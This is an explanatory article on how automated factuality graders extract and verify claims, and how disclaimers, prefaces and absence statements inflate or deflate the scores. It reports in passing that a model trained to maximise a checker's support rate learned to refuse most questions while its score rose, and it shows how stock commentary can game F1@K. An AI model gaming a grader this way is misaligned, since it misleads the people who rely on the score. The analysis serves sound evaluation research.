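# Why automated factuality graders count disclaimers, hedges and other model commentary as supported claims

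## How automated graders score the factuality of an answer

An automated factuality grader is a program, usually built on a large language model, that estimates how much of another model's answer is true. Developers use graders because long answers mix true and false statements, and human checking is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check model-written biographies, at a cost of $4 per biography. The average biography had 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the model.

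A grader breaks the answer into short statements, compares each with evidence and reports the share that the evidence supports. Answers from chat assistants contain claims, which are statements about the subject that evidence could show to be true or false. They also contain commentary, which is text about the answer, the model or the conversation, such as "Here is what I found" or "As an AI model I can make mistakes". Wikipedia can neither confirm nor refute a sentence like that. A grader that includes one among its statements still has to label it, and the label affects the reported share.

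### Extraction, evidence, verification, division

Most graders of long answers follow the steps that *EAVer* (2026), which proposes a different design, summarises as decompose, search and verify. They then use division to turn the resulting labels into a score.

In the extraction step, a language model breaks the answer into a list of short statements, each carrying one piece of information. Min and colleagues called these atomic facts and borrowed the idea from research on evaluating summaries. They considered whole sentences too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Later graders also replace pronouns with names so that each statement makes sense on its own. For example, "It is 330 metres tall" becomes "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall."

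The grader then looks for evidence. The original FActScore program retrieves passages from Wikipedia. SAFE, a successor described in *ElementCheck* (2026), generates web search queries for each fact. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), built for more varied text, uses the claim itself as the query and keeps at most ten results. Some newer graders save time by merging or skipping steps. VeriFastScore extracts and verifies claims in roughly one pass of a small model, and FaStFact uses a confidence check to avoid unnecessary searches.

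In verification, a model reads a statement alongside its evidence and labels the statement. FActScore's automated version places the retrieved passages before the statement, adds "True or False?", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. Other graders allow a third label when the evidence is inconclusive.

Division gives factual precision, the number of supported statements divided by the number of statements checked. For a single answer *y*, Min and colleagues wrote it as

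$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the answer, $C$ is the knowledge source, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered; prompts where it declined drop out. Since the average runs over answers, a two-sentence answer weighs as much as a full page.

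The measure now in general use comes from FActScore. *LLMpedia* (2026), an evaluation of model-written encyclopedia articles, credits FActScore with establishing the approach. *Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps the same definition of factual precision and adds a measure of recall, which is how many of the facts that belong in an answer appear there. Recall addresses a weakness that Min and colleagues noted in FActScore, that a model can raise its precision by writing less. They advised reporting the score together with the share of prompts declined and the average number of facts per answer. Song and colleagues instead combine precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum once the number of supported claims in an answer reaches the median number extracted for its domain.

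A factual precision score depends on which claims are counted in the denominator as well as on how they are labeled. Annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so "unsupported" often means only that the search found nothing decisive. On these labels, its method gives a precision of 55% (176 of 320). *LLMpedia* leaves unverifiable claims out of the denominator, which would raise the figure to 95% (176 of 185).

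OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company runs this procedure. To score answers to public test prompts, OpenAI uses its o3 model to list the factual claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and mark each one true, false or unsure. The card reports the result as an error rate. OpenAI also compared a related grader, which scores answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with human reviewers. The grader and the reviewers agreed on 75% of claims, and after inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did.

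### A measure built for biographies

Min and colleagues tested their method only on biographies. They asked models to write one for each of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. Biographies suited them because they consist of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well, with few contradictions. The automated version's average score came within 2 percentage points of the human average, but a false statement marked supported can cancel a true one marked unsupported in an average. When ChatGPT was the verifier, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported.

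The formula rests on three stated assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. A greeting breaks the first assumption because the source has no bearing on it. Under the second, the greeting counts as much as a date of birth.

This hardly matters in a biography, where nearly every sentence makes a claim, but it matters more in chat answers. Song and colleagues counted verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers and found 2.08 for biographies, 0.92 for prompts from ShareGPT (a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared) and 0.03 for creative stories. An average of 0.92 means that at least 8% of the sentences in a typical chat answer contain nothing to verify, and the true share is higher because some sentences contain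 several claims. These unverifiable sentences include advice, opinion and invented examples as well as commentary. Song and colleagues conclude that FActScore and SAFE, which extract everything, suit only formulaic text that is dense with facts.

The human annotators in the FActScore study could label a statement irrelevant, whereas the program chooses only between true and false. Even so, a remark close to commentary counted as not supported and lowered the score. The remark, that a man's "life is not well-documented, and there is little information available about him", was one of 30 errors that the researchers sampled from PerplexityAI, a model with web search. It resembles an absence statement, a sentence reporting that the model or its documents lack some information.

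### World knowledge and supplied documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factuality. One is whether an answer agrees with general knowledge of the world, which a grader checks against Wikipedia or the open web. The other is whether it agrees with material the model received with the question, such as a contract, a medical study or search results.

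The usual name for agreement with supplied material is faithfulness, or groundedness. Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, part of the documentation for a widely used evaluation library, defines it in the same steps as above: identify the claims in the answer, check whether each one follows from the retrieved context, and divide the supported claims by all the claims. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* prints the same formula. (Its entry also mixes in an unrelated sense of the word, from research on whether an explanation reflects how a model really reached its output.)

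Faithfulness to a source is different from truth. A summary that repeats a mistake in the source document is faithful but false, and a correct date from the model's training data is unfaithful if it doesn't appear in the document. The choice of evidence also affects how some commentary is graded. A grader given the documents can check "I could not find its cost in the documents" against them, while a grader that searches the web may find the cost and mark the sentence wrong.

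### Shares of claims and verdicts on whole answers

Some graders give one verdict on the whole answer instead of averaging over claims. In the document-based part of the FACTS benchmark, two judge models each read the full answer and return a single label. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if every claim in it is grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses whole-answer verdicts. It reports how often the model makes any error on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

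Claim-level and answer-level scores can rank models differently. A chart in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports both for the same answers. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of answers contained at least one major error. The older GPT-4o was marginally worse by claims (12.9%) and slightly better by answers (20.6%). These gaps are small, and only the claim-level figure includes minor errors. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were nearly the same, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

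### What a chat answer contains

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built a grader for real user conversations. They prompted a language model to split each answer into units and assign each unit one of seven types. These types are the most useful inventory of the text in chat answers. Four of the examples below come from one of the prompt's worked examples, an answer comparing two graphics cards.

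| Unit type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Objective information open to verification | "The RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 GB/s" |
| Claim | An assertion expressing a position or viewpoint | "The RTX 3060 is a powerful GPU" |
| Instruction | Guidance on how to do something | Advice to consider power consumption before buying |
| Data format | Code, equations, tables and other structured content | A table of prices |
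| Meta statement | Disclaimers, acknowledgments and other remarks about the answer or the responder | "I'm here to help you make an informed decision" |
| Question | A query | "Would you like more detail?" |
| Other | Relevant content that fits none of the above | |

FactBench uses "claim" in a narrower sense than usual. Its facts and claims both assert something about the subject, and FactBench verifies only these two types. Most commentary is classified as meta statement, including boilerplate, the stock greetings, prefaces and disclaimers that recur from answer to answer. Instructions are harder to classify because they concern the subject but often assert nothing that a source could confirm. FactBench has no type for hedges, words such as "may" or "possibly" that weaken the speaker's commitment, because a hedge is part of a fact or claim.

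### The Eiffel Tower example

Suppose a model receives a document containing three facts about the Eiffel Tower: it was completed in 1889, it is 330 metres tall, and it was built by Gustave Eiffel's company. A user asks about the tower, and the model replies in six sentences. For simplicity, the grader treats each sentence as one statement and checks it against the document. The table shows three ways of scoring the reply.

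| Sentence | Kind of text | Claims only | All commentary passes | All commentary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is what I found." | Commentary (preface) | left out | supported | unsupported |
| "The tower was completed in 1889." | Claim | supported | supported | supported |
| "It may be about 330 metres tall." | Hedged claim | supported | supported | supported |
| "It was designed by Frank Lloyd Wright." | Claim | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
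| "I could not find its cost in the documents." | Commentary (absence statement) | left out | supported | unsupported |
| "As an AI model I can make mistakes, so please check official sources." | Commentary (disclaimer) | left out | supported | unsupported |
| **Score** | | **2 of 3 (67%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** | **2 of 6 (33%)** |

The hedged height counts as a supported claim in all three columns. Each column has two correct claims about the tower and one wrong one. The 50-point difference between the second and third scores comes entirely from three sentences that state nothing about the tower.

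A single verdict on the whole answer would be "inaccurate" in every column, because the sentence that mentions Frank Lloyd Wright contains a factual error. Without that sentence, the reply has no factual errors and scores 100% under the first two methods. Under the third it scores 2 of 5, or 40%, and a single verdict would still be "inaccurate" if commentary counted as a failure.

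## How text that asserts no fact comes to be marked supported

Commentary raises a factuality score only if the extractor lists it as a statement to check and the verifier marks it supported. Extractors list it when their instructions are to break down everything. Verifiers may mark it supported because they accept whatever the evidence does not contradict, because the commentary is true of the documents, because a rating rule accepts sensible advice, or because the evidence includes the model's own earlier messages.

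Two of these causes are visible in published outputs, where extractors list commentary as claims and graders give perfect scores to claims that the evidence never mentions. The other causes are inferences from published rules and examples.

### Extraction that leaves nothing out

SAFE extracts everything, as FActScore does, because it reuses FActScore's prompt and adds only a short task description. That prompt produces odd lists on text other than biographies. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extractor on texts from eight sources, including Reddit anecdotes, web pages and chat answers. Three annotators compared the results with lists from VeriScore, which tries to leave out unverifiable content, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They criticised SAFE statements such as "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV", "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes".

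None of those four is commentary in the strict sense, but a footnote in the same paper has a closer case. SAFE's extractor listed "As always, there is some disclaimer" as a claim, and a later step, the relevance check, removed it. Song and colleagues ran the full process on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 statements. Of those removed, 42% were tautologies or not claims, and the other 58% were relevant claims it should have kept. The comparison with VeriScore skipped the relevance check to save time and money, so the complete SAFE might have discarded "3.2 is a number" too. The paper therefore shows that commentary can be extracted as a claim, but not how often a verifier then marks it supported.

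*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) includes the criterion that extractors should capture all the verifiable information in a text and leave out anything unverifiable. An extractor instructed to be complete can capture all the verifiable information but still include unverifiable material.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the last sentence of the reply was "As an AI model I can make mistakes, so please check official sources." An extractor that splits sentences and makes each piece stand alone could turn it into three statements:

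- The responder is an AI model.
- AI models can make mistakes.
- People should check official sources about the Eiffel Tower.

The disclaimer now counts as three statements in the denominator instead of one. The second statement also no longer refers to the conversation and reads like an ordinary, true claim about the world. According to *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the evaluation software company Langfuse, verifier models tend to mark true statements as supported unless the prompt forbids outside knowledge. A verifier with that tendency would mark "AI models can make mistakes" as supported even though the documents contain only three facts about a tower.

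### Passing whatever the evidence does not contradict

DeepEval is a widely used library for testing applications built on language models. Its faithfulness metric divides the number of truthful claims by the total number of claims, which looks the same as the Ragas formula. But according to its documentation, DeepEval counts a claim as truthful if "it does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context" (the documents retrieved for the question), even if the claim doesn't appear in them.

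DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation for a port of DeepEval's code to another programming language, sets out the steps. A language model extracts claims from the answer and a list of facts from the documents. It then gives each claim one of three verdicts: "yes" if the documents support it, "no" if they contradict it, and "idk" (I don't know) if they do not mention it. The score is

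$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{idk}}}{n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{idk}} + n_{\text{no}}}$$

In one of the port's own examples, the document mentions support for JSON, and the answer adds support for XML, another data format. The verdict on the XML claim is "idk", and the claim gets full credit. An answer scores zero only if the documents contradict every claim in it.

DeepEval's `penalize_ambiguous_claims` option, which is off by default, stops "idk" claims from counting as faithful. DeepEval's definition of a truthful claim is older than this option. Earlier documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, gives the same definition but lists no such option, and it describes the metric as "more concerned with contradictions".

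*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a blog post by eyanpen, describes a retrieval system that answered a question about how phones set up data sessions on a 5G network. The answer described the components in detail, but the retrieved text consisted only of tables of contents. The judge returned "idk" for all 20 claims, and DeepEval reported a score of 1.00, explaining that there were no contradictions. With the option on, the formula gives 0.00. This is a single case, but it agrees with the port's formula and is easy to reproduce.

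The example concerns technical claims, and extending it to commentary is an inference, though a small one. Retrieved documents about a tower will rarely contradict a greeting or a disclaimer, so if the extractor includes such a sentence as a claim, the default rule will almost always mark it as supported.

The rule can be compared with the stricter one that Song and colleagues use. They treat a claim $c$ as a set of parts $p$, each of which has to find support in some piece of evidence $e$ and meet no contradiction:

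$$\text{supported}(c) \iff \forall p \in c\,\big[\exists e\ \text{support}(e,p) \,\wedge\, \neg\exists e\ \text{contradict}(e,p)\big]$$

In the same notation, the no-contradiction standard keeps only the second condition:

$$\text{truthful}(c) \iff \forall p \in c\,\big[\neg\exists e\ \text{contradict}(e,p)\big]$$

The Eiffel Tower document neither supports nor contradicts "Here is what I found", so the sentence fails the first test and passes the second.

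For ordinary claims, the two standards can give very different results. Annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, and precision was 55% under the strict standard. Another 128 claims had some part that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. Counting those as supported too would raise precision to 95% (304 of 320).

Graders have other ways of handling a statement that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes systems that leave such statements out of the calculation and others that give them half credit. Ragas gives them no credit. In Meshkov's example, an answer lists three heart attack symptoms that appear in the document and a fourth, fever, that does not. Ragas scores the answer 3 out of 4, while DeepEval's default formula would score it 4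 out of 4.

The table shows the result of applying these rules to the Eiffel Tower reply, assuming all six sentences reach the verifier and it returns "idk" for the preface, the absence statement and the disclaimer.

| Treatment of "idk" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit (DeepEval's default) | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Left out of the calculation | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Half credit | 3.5 of 6 | 58% |
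| No credit (DeepEval with the option on) | 2 of 6 | 33% |

Leaving undecided statements out gives 67%, the same as scoring the claims alone. This removes commentary, but it also removes any invented claim that the documents don't mention. If the model had added that the tower has forty lifts, the verdict would be "idk" and the invention would not affect the score. Turning on DeepEval's option also has a drawback. In eyanpen's tests, the judge also returned "idk" for a fair summary of details in the documents, because no passage confirmed the summary directly.

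Meshkov also compared both libraries with human ratings of 172 news summaries. Ragas's scores had a rank correlation of 0.676 with the human ratings, and DeepEval's had 0.395. This is weak evidence that crediting unmentioned claims makes a score less informative, because the libraries may differ in more than this rule. Meshkov also describes DeepEval's verdicts as "fully", "partially" and "not", which does not match DeepEval's documentation.

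DeepEval users could easily miss the rule because the documentation is inconsistent. The page that defines truthful claims also has an FAQ answer that contradicts the definition, by counting a true statement as unfaithful if it is absent from the retrieved text. Confident AI's page on the same metric for its commercial platform likewise describes a count of claims that the context supports. The port's formula and eyanpen's result both match the definition, not these descriptions.

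The faithfulness score also depends on which mode DeepEval runs in. In one alternative mode, a separate model called Jev judges the whole answer using three questions. Two ask how far the documents support the answer and together carry three quarters of the weight, while the third asks about contradictions. Faithfulness scores from this mode and the default mode therefore measure different things.

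Other evaluation tools besides DeepEval use this standard. The *Faithfulness* page from Maxim, another evaluation vendor, describes a metric that works "by checking for contradictions". Under one judge prompt that AWS publishes for Amazon Bedrock, an answer is unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context or if the task required the model to rely on the context. An evasive answer with no information is "faithful by default" under that prompt. AWS's prompt for a Llama judge has the same contradiction rule but lacks the sentence about evasive answers, so two teams using Bedrock could get different grades for the same evasive answer because they chose different judge models.

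### Commentary that is true of the documents

A careful verifier can correctly mark "I could not find its cost in the documents" as supported, because the Eiffel Tower document gives no cost. In DeepEval that would be a "yes" instead of an "idk", and the reply would score 3 of 6 with the option on. Making the verifier stricter or more accurate does not help, since the label is right. But the sentence is about the documents, while the score is supposed to describe what the model wrote about the tower.

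Graders also mark descriptions of the documents as supported. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, includes an example in which a user asks what the search results contained about Python. The reply that they "indicated that Python is a high-level programming language" receives the top score, which is reasonable because the user asked about the results. But in eyanpen's case, the retrieved text consisted of lines reporting that a document had a section called "5.6 Session Management". An answer that repeated this would be fully faithful but would tell the user nothing about how a phone sets up a session.

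A verifier can also pass an absence statement that is false. DeepEval compares claims with a list of facts that it extracts from the documents. The setting `truths_extraction_limit` can cap this list, keeping only the facts that the judge model rates most important. If the document gave the tower's cost but the list omitted it, "I could not find its cost" would look correct, or at least uncontradicted. There is no cap by default, but the extractor can still overlook a fact.

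This cause is inferred from what it means for documents to support a sentence. The examples show how it would happen but not how often.

### Rules that accept reasonable advice

Under some rating rules, a sentence passes because it is sensible. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and an AI verifier at Google DeepMind could check Gemini's answers together. Its instructions to human raters treat a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, which applies the same no-contradiction standard to the open web. An opinion or recommendation is accurate if it is "reasonable and widely held".

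"Please check official sources" is a recommendation that few people would call unreasonable. A rater who followed the rule, or an automated grader with the rule in its prompt, could therefore mark it accurate. The same is true of advice to consult a doctor or compare prices before buying.

Such a rule makes sense because chat answers contain a lot of advice, and marking sound advice as an error would make the score look wrong to the people who read it. Meshkov gives the example of a support assistant that suggests restarting a router, checking the cables and checking the account balance. The company's procedure mentions only the first two, so a strict grader gives 0.67. Meshkov expects a human expert to give 0.8 to 0.9, because the third suggestion is a reasonable addition. The rule becomes a problem when a report presents the resulting score as the share of facts that evidence supports.

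The rule may not have inflated anything in the study by Jain and colleagues, because raters could mark a sentence as needing no assessment if it contained no factual claim. Three trained raters labeled each sentence for the test set, and the researchers discarded every sentence that even one rater marked this way. The remaining 1,918 sentences were supposed to contain something to check. The paper documents the wording of the rule, but the rule's effect on commentary is an inference.

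The same filtering limits what the paper's results can show about commentary. The AI verifier agreed with the trained raters on 87.7% of the test sentences, but the filtering had already removed most greetings and disclaimers from that set. The verifier's possible labels were "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and "accurate", with none for a sentence that makes no claim. If it were run on complete answers, it would have to give each greeting one of those four labels.

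### Earlier replies as evidence

The Strands evaluator judges the agent's latest response against the conversation history, which its documentation defines as "All prior messages and tool executions". This includes the agent's own messages, and the description does not distinguish what the agent read in a document from what it asserted without a source.

Suppose the model answers the first question about the Eiffel Tower with "It was designed by Frank Lloyd Wright." The user then asks for the architect's name again, and the model repeats it. The second reply agrees with the history, which now includes the first reply. A judge that follows the definition literally could call the second reply completely faithful, although the only support for the claim is the model's earlier mistake. A careful judge might detect the conflict with the retrieved document, which names Gustave Eiffel's company.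 If the document named no designer, even a careful judge could check the claim only against the model's earlier reply.

Including the conversation history in the evidence helps commentary get marked supported even more than it helps claims, because much commentary is about the conversation. A grader can't check "Here is what I found" against a document about a tower, but it can confirm the sentence from a history in which the model ran a search and received results. The history also confirms "As I mentioned earlier" and "You asked about the tower's height".

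The Strands evaluator gives the whole response one verdict on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, so commentary does not add to a count of supported claims, but it could still influence the verdict. In the documentation's example of a mixed response, the agent describes the search results correctly, then adds that Python is the fastest language, which the results did not contain. The response scores 0.5, which is the pass mark.

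DeepEval's faithfulness metric avoids the problem if developers supply only retrieved documents as context. Maxim's accepts conversation history as an optional input and checks whether an answer agrees with the user's question as well as the documents. A false assumption in the question might therefore help support an answer that repeats it.

No published study appears to have measured how often a model's earlier statements support its later ones in this way. The nearest work is *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which concerns simulated patients for mental health interviews. *PsyInterviewee* notes that an unsupported clinical claim can stay consistent from one turn to the next, so it measures whether the simulated patient matches a profile written in advance separately from whether the dialogue agrees with itself. A grader that uses the whole history as evidence merges the two. The risk of circular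 support is so far only inferred from the published definition of the evidence.

### Why some graders mark commentary unsupported

Song and colleagues worried that FActScore and SAFE produce scores that are too low, because extracting unverifiable content "can unfairly penalize models". The same extraction problem inflates scores elsewhere, but FActScore and SAFE look for positive evidence. When an extractor passes them a sentence that no source could confirm, the search will most likely find nothing and the sentence will count against the model.

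VeriScore's verifier works in the same way, so it is important to keep commentary from reaching it. Song and colleagues looked for further evidence on 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive. Two were too vague to check. The full text of a web page confirmed one that the search snippet had not. For the other 12, further searching found a weak contradiction of one and nothing decisive on the rest. A verifier that requires support marks all 15 claims unsupported, and it would mark a greeting unsupported too.

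A later audit found that VeriScore errs more often when it labels a claim "unsupported" than when it labels one "supported". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had annotators judge 300 claims, 200 from biographies and 100 from more general prompts, using only the evidence that the grader had. Where the annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels and only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These percentages do not carry over to all claims, because the sample was balanced across different versions of the benchmark, and they cover only statements that had already passed an extractor. Still, they are evidence against the view that verifiers are lenient in general.

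A grader that uses web search may mark some commentary as supported and some as unsupported. When Song and colleagues examined 80 claims alongside their search results, the supported ones resembled encyclopedic writing and matched the results in wording or meaning. "AI models can make mistakes" would probably match, since many web pages make the same point. "The assistant found information about the Eiffel Tower" probably would not, so a reply's disclaimer could raise its score while its preface lowers it.

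Graders that work from supplied documents can be just as strict. The evaluator from Arize, another vendor, labels a whole response unfaithful if it contains information that is not in the context. The judge model decides whether a disclaimer counts as information, and one that applies the rule literally could fail an otherwise faithful answer because of a disclaimer. Langfuse's guide tells developers to state in the prompt that hedges, questions to the user and statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation" are not claims and must not lower the score. Otherwise, the guide warns, the judge penalizes "exactly the honest behavior you want". Counting those sentences as supported would also avoid the penalty, but it would inflate the score again. Leaving them out of both the numerator and the denominator avoids both errors.

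## How far commentary moves the score

In the Eiffel Tower example, three sentences of commentary raised a 67% score to 83% or lowered it to 33%. The size and direction of the change depend on how accurate the claims are, how much commentary the grader counts, and how often it marks that commentary supported.

### The formula

Suppose an answer contains $N$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, so its factual precision is $P = S/N$. The extractor also lists $b$ pieces of commentary, and the verifier marks a share $q$ of them supported. The score becomes

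$$\frac{S + qb}{N + b}$$

Since $S = PN$, subtracting the original precision gives the change:

$$\frac{S + qb}{N + b} - P = \frac{b\,(q - P)}{N + b}$$

Commentary makes up a fraction $b/(N+b)$ of the list. The new score is a weighted average of $P$ and $q$, and a larger share of commentary pulls it closer to $q$. The score rises only if $q$ is greater than $P$, meaning that commentary passes more often than the claims do. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for sentences that a model copies from its source documents. Copied sentences nearly always pass, so replacing a sentence in the model's own words with a copied one tends to raise the score, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

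An answer with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 60%. If it also contains five pieces of commentary and the grader counts them all as supported, the score rises to 73% (11 of 15). If the grader counts only one of the five as supported, the score falls to 47% (7 of 15). The table adds a weaker and a stronger answer with the same amount of commentary.

| Supported claims out of 10 | Commentary left out | All five pieces pass | One of the five passes |
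|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 73% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 93% | 67% |

When all the commentary passes, the weakest answer gains 27 points and the strongest gains 3. When a strict verifier rejects it, the strongest answer loses the most. In both cases the gap between the best and worst answers shrinks from 70 points to 47, because commentary makes up a third of each list and is scored the same way in both. Commentary can therefore make models look more alike even when they all write the same amount of it.

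Commentary can also change the order of two models if one writes more of it than the other. A rival that gets seven of ten claims right and writes no commentary scores 70%. It should beat the answer with six correct claims, but that answer scores 73%. Four pieces of commentary graded as supported would have been enough (10 of 14, or 71%). Two sentences might supply all four, since $b$ counts extracted statements rather than sentences, and an extractor can split one disclaimer into three.

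Stock commentary changes the score most in short answers. Suppose a model ends every answer with a disclaimer that the extractor turns into two statements, and the grader marks both as supported. An answer with one correct claim out of two goes from 50% to 75%, while an answer with twenty correct claims out of forty goes from 50% to 52%. If the overall score is an average over answers, both answers have equal weight, even though the short one gains 25 points and the long one gains 2.

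### F1@K

Song and colleagues took their way of combining precision with recall, called F1@K, from SAFE. $K$ is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall, in their case the median number extracted for the domain. With $P$ as above, recall and the combined score are

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and F1@K is 0 if $S$ is 0. VeriScore averages this over the answers in a domain. The measure is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which proposes a way to make long answers more factual, adopts VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

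As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N + K}$$

With $K = 20$, the answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 12/30, or 0.40. Adding five pieces of commentary that the grader marks as supported raises the score to 22/35, or 0.63. The score rises by more than the 13-point gain in precision because the commentary counts as both accuracy and detail. The rival with seven correct claims scores 0.47.

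Commentary also needs a much lower pass rate to help. Adding it raises F1@K whenever

$$q > \frac{S}{N + K}$$

which is half the answer's current F1@K. In the example the threshold is 0.20, compared with 0.60 for precision. If one of the five pieces passes, precision falls from 60% to 47% but F1@K stays at exactly 0.40. A verifier that rejects most commentary can therefore still reward a model for writing it. Once an answer has $K$ supported statements, recall is at its maximum and further commentary affects only precision.

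The commentary can also change $K$, the median number of extracted statements. If the extractor lists commentary for every model, $K$ goes up. Suppose it rises from 20 to 25. The rival without commentary drops from 0.47 to 0.40, although its answer hasn't changed, while the answer with commentary scores 0.55. Scores are quite sensitive to $K$ in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the same model's biographies scored 0.442 with $K$ at 5 and 0.331 with $K$ at 29, the medians from two different sets of models.

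*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects the median as an estimate of how many claims a complete answer should contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This makes a trade-off between accuracy and length easier to see, but commentary can inflate the number of supported claims even more easily than it can inflate F1@K, because the number rises with every claim marked as supported and never falls when one is marked as unsupported. In the example, it rises from 6 to 11.

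### How often commentary passes

The formula requires a value for $q$, but published work gives only rough indications of it. For absence statements, the indications from two recent papers conflict.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested assistants on three-part questions when their reference material covered only some of the parts. A good answer had to say, or at least leave open, what the material did not cover. Mohammadi scored 20 hand-labeled answers with Ragas's faithfulness metric, and all 20 scored below 1, including five in which Mohammadi found no unsupported claims. Ragas had counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on figures in the material. An answer whose claims are all supported has $P = 1$, so commentary can only lower its score. The pilot was small, had one labeler and gives no pass rate, but it shows a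 strict grader lowering scores because answers admitted a gap.

Pham and colleagues' results imply a high pass rate for similar sentences. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of its sentences that a checking model found supported by supplied passages, with a penalty for copying. After training, Qwen declined to answer 64.5% of the test questions, yet its average score rose from 87.1% to 92.0%. If the average is taken over answers, the refusals must have scored at least 88% on average, even if every other answer was perfect. That figure probably overstates how often ordinary refusals pass, because training favoured whatever wording the checker accepted. Still, it shows that a checker can give high marks to answers in which every sentence declines to answer.

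The choice of verifier also made a large difference in *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical answers. The researchers had a language model expand 300 doctors' replies from a Reddit forum with explanations and sympathetic remarks, then scored the expanded answers using several extractors and verifiers. In a hand check of three answers, 28% of the statements from FActScore's extractor were unverifiable, such as "I spoke to your doctor". The study's own extractor, designed for medical text, reduced this to 15%.

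| Extractor | GPT-4o as verifier | OpenBioLLM as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% |

The two verifiers, GPT-4o and the medical model OpenBioLLM, judged the statements from their own knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to mark unverifiable statements false, while OpenBioLLM marked most invalid statements true. As a result, the same list of statements scored 32% with GPT-4o and 84% with OpenBioLLM.

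Even with the lenient verifier, though, FActScore's longer list scored lower than MedScore's. This fits the formula, since commentary can barely raise a score of 95%. But unverifiable statements can't explain the whole gap under GPT-4o. If 28% of the list failed and the rest scored 70%, the total would be 51%, but it was 32%. Some of the difference must come from other faults in FActScore's extractor, which also produced vague fragments and dropped conditions such as "if the pain gets worse".

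Huang and colleagues also checked the statements against the original doctors' replies. This choice of evidence produced a high pass rate because many unverifiable statements matched what the doctor had written. The researchers describe the resulting scores as inflated.

### Scores with and without a relevance filter

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* provides the closest measurement for claim-by-claim scores. The researchers compared the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions they had trained using published methods for improving factuality. Each model wrote biographies for 495 prompts and answered 253 fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set. The researchers scored the answers with VeriScore. They then had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and scored the answers again, giving credit only for relevant claims.

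The table shows average precision before and after this filter. A few prompts dropped out of the comparison, leaving 490 biographies and 248 instructions.

| Variant | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | Alpaca-Fact, before | Alpaca-Fact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
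| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every variant that answered at length. FAITH's precision hardly changed because its answers were usually a word or two. Its low Alpaca-Fact score comes mostly from answers with no claims. The original model's F1@K also fell, from 0.370 to 0.325 on biographies and from 0.615 to 0.500 on Alpaca-Fact.

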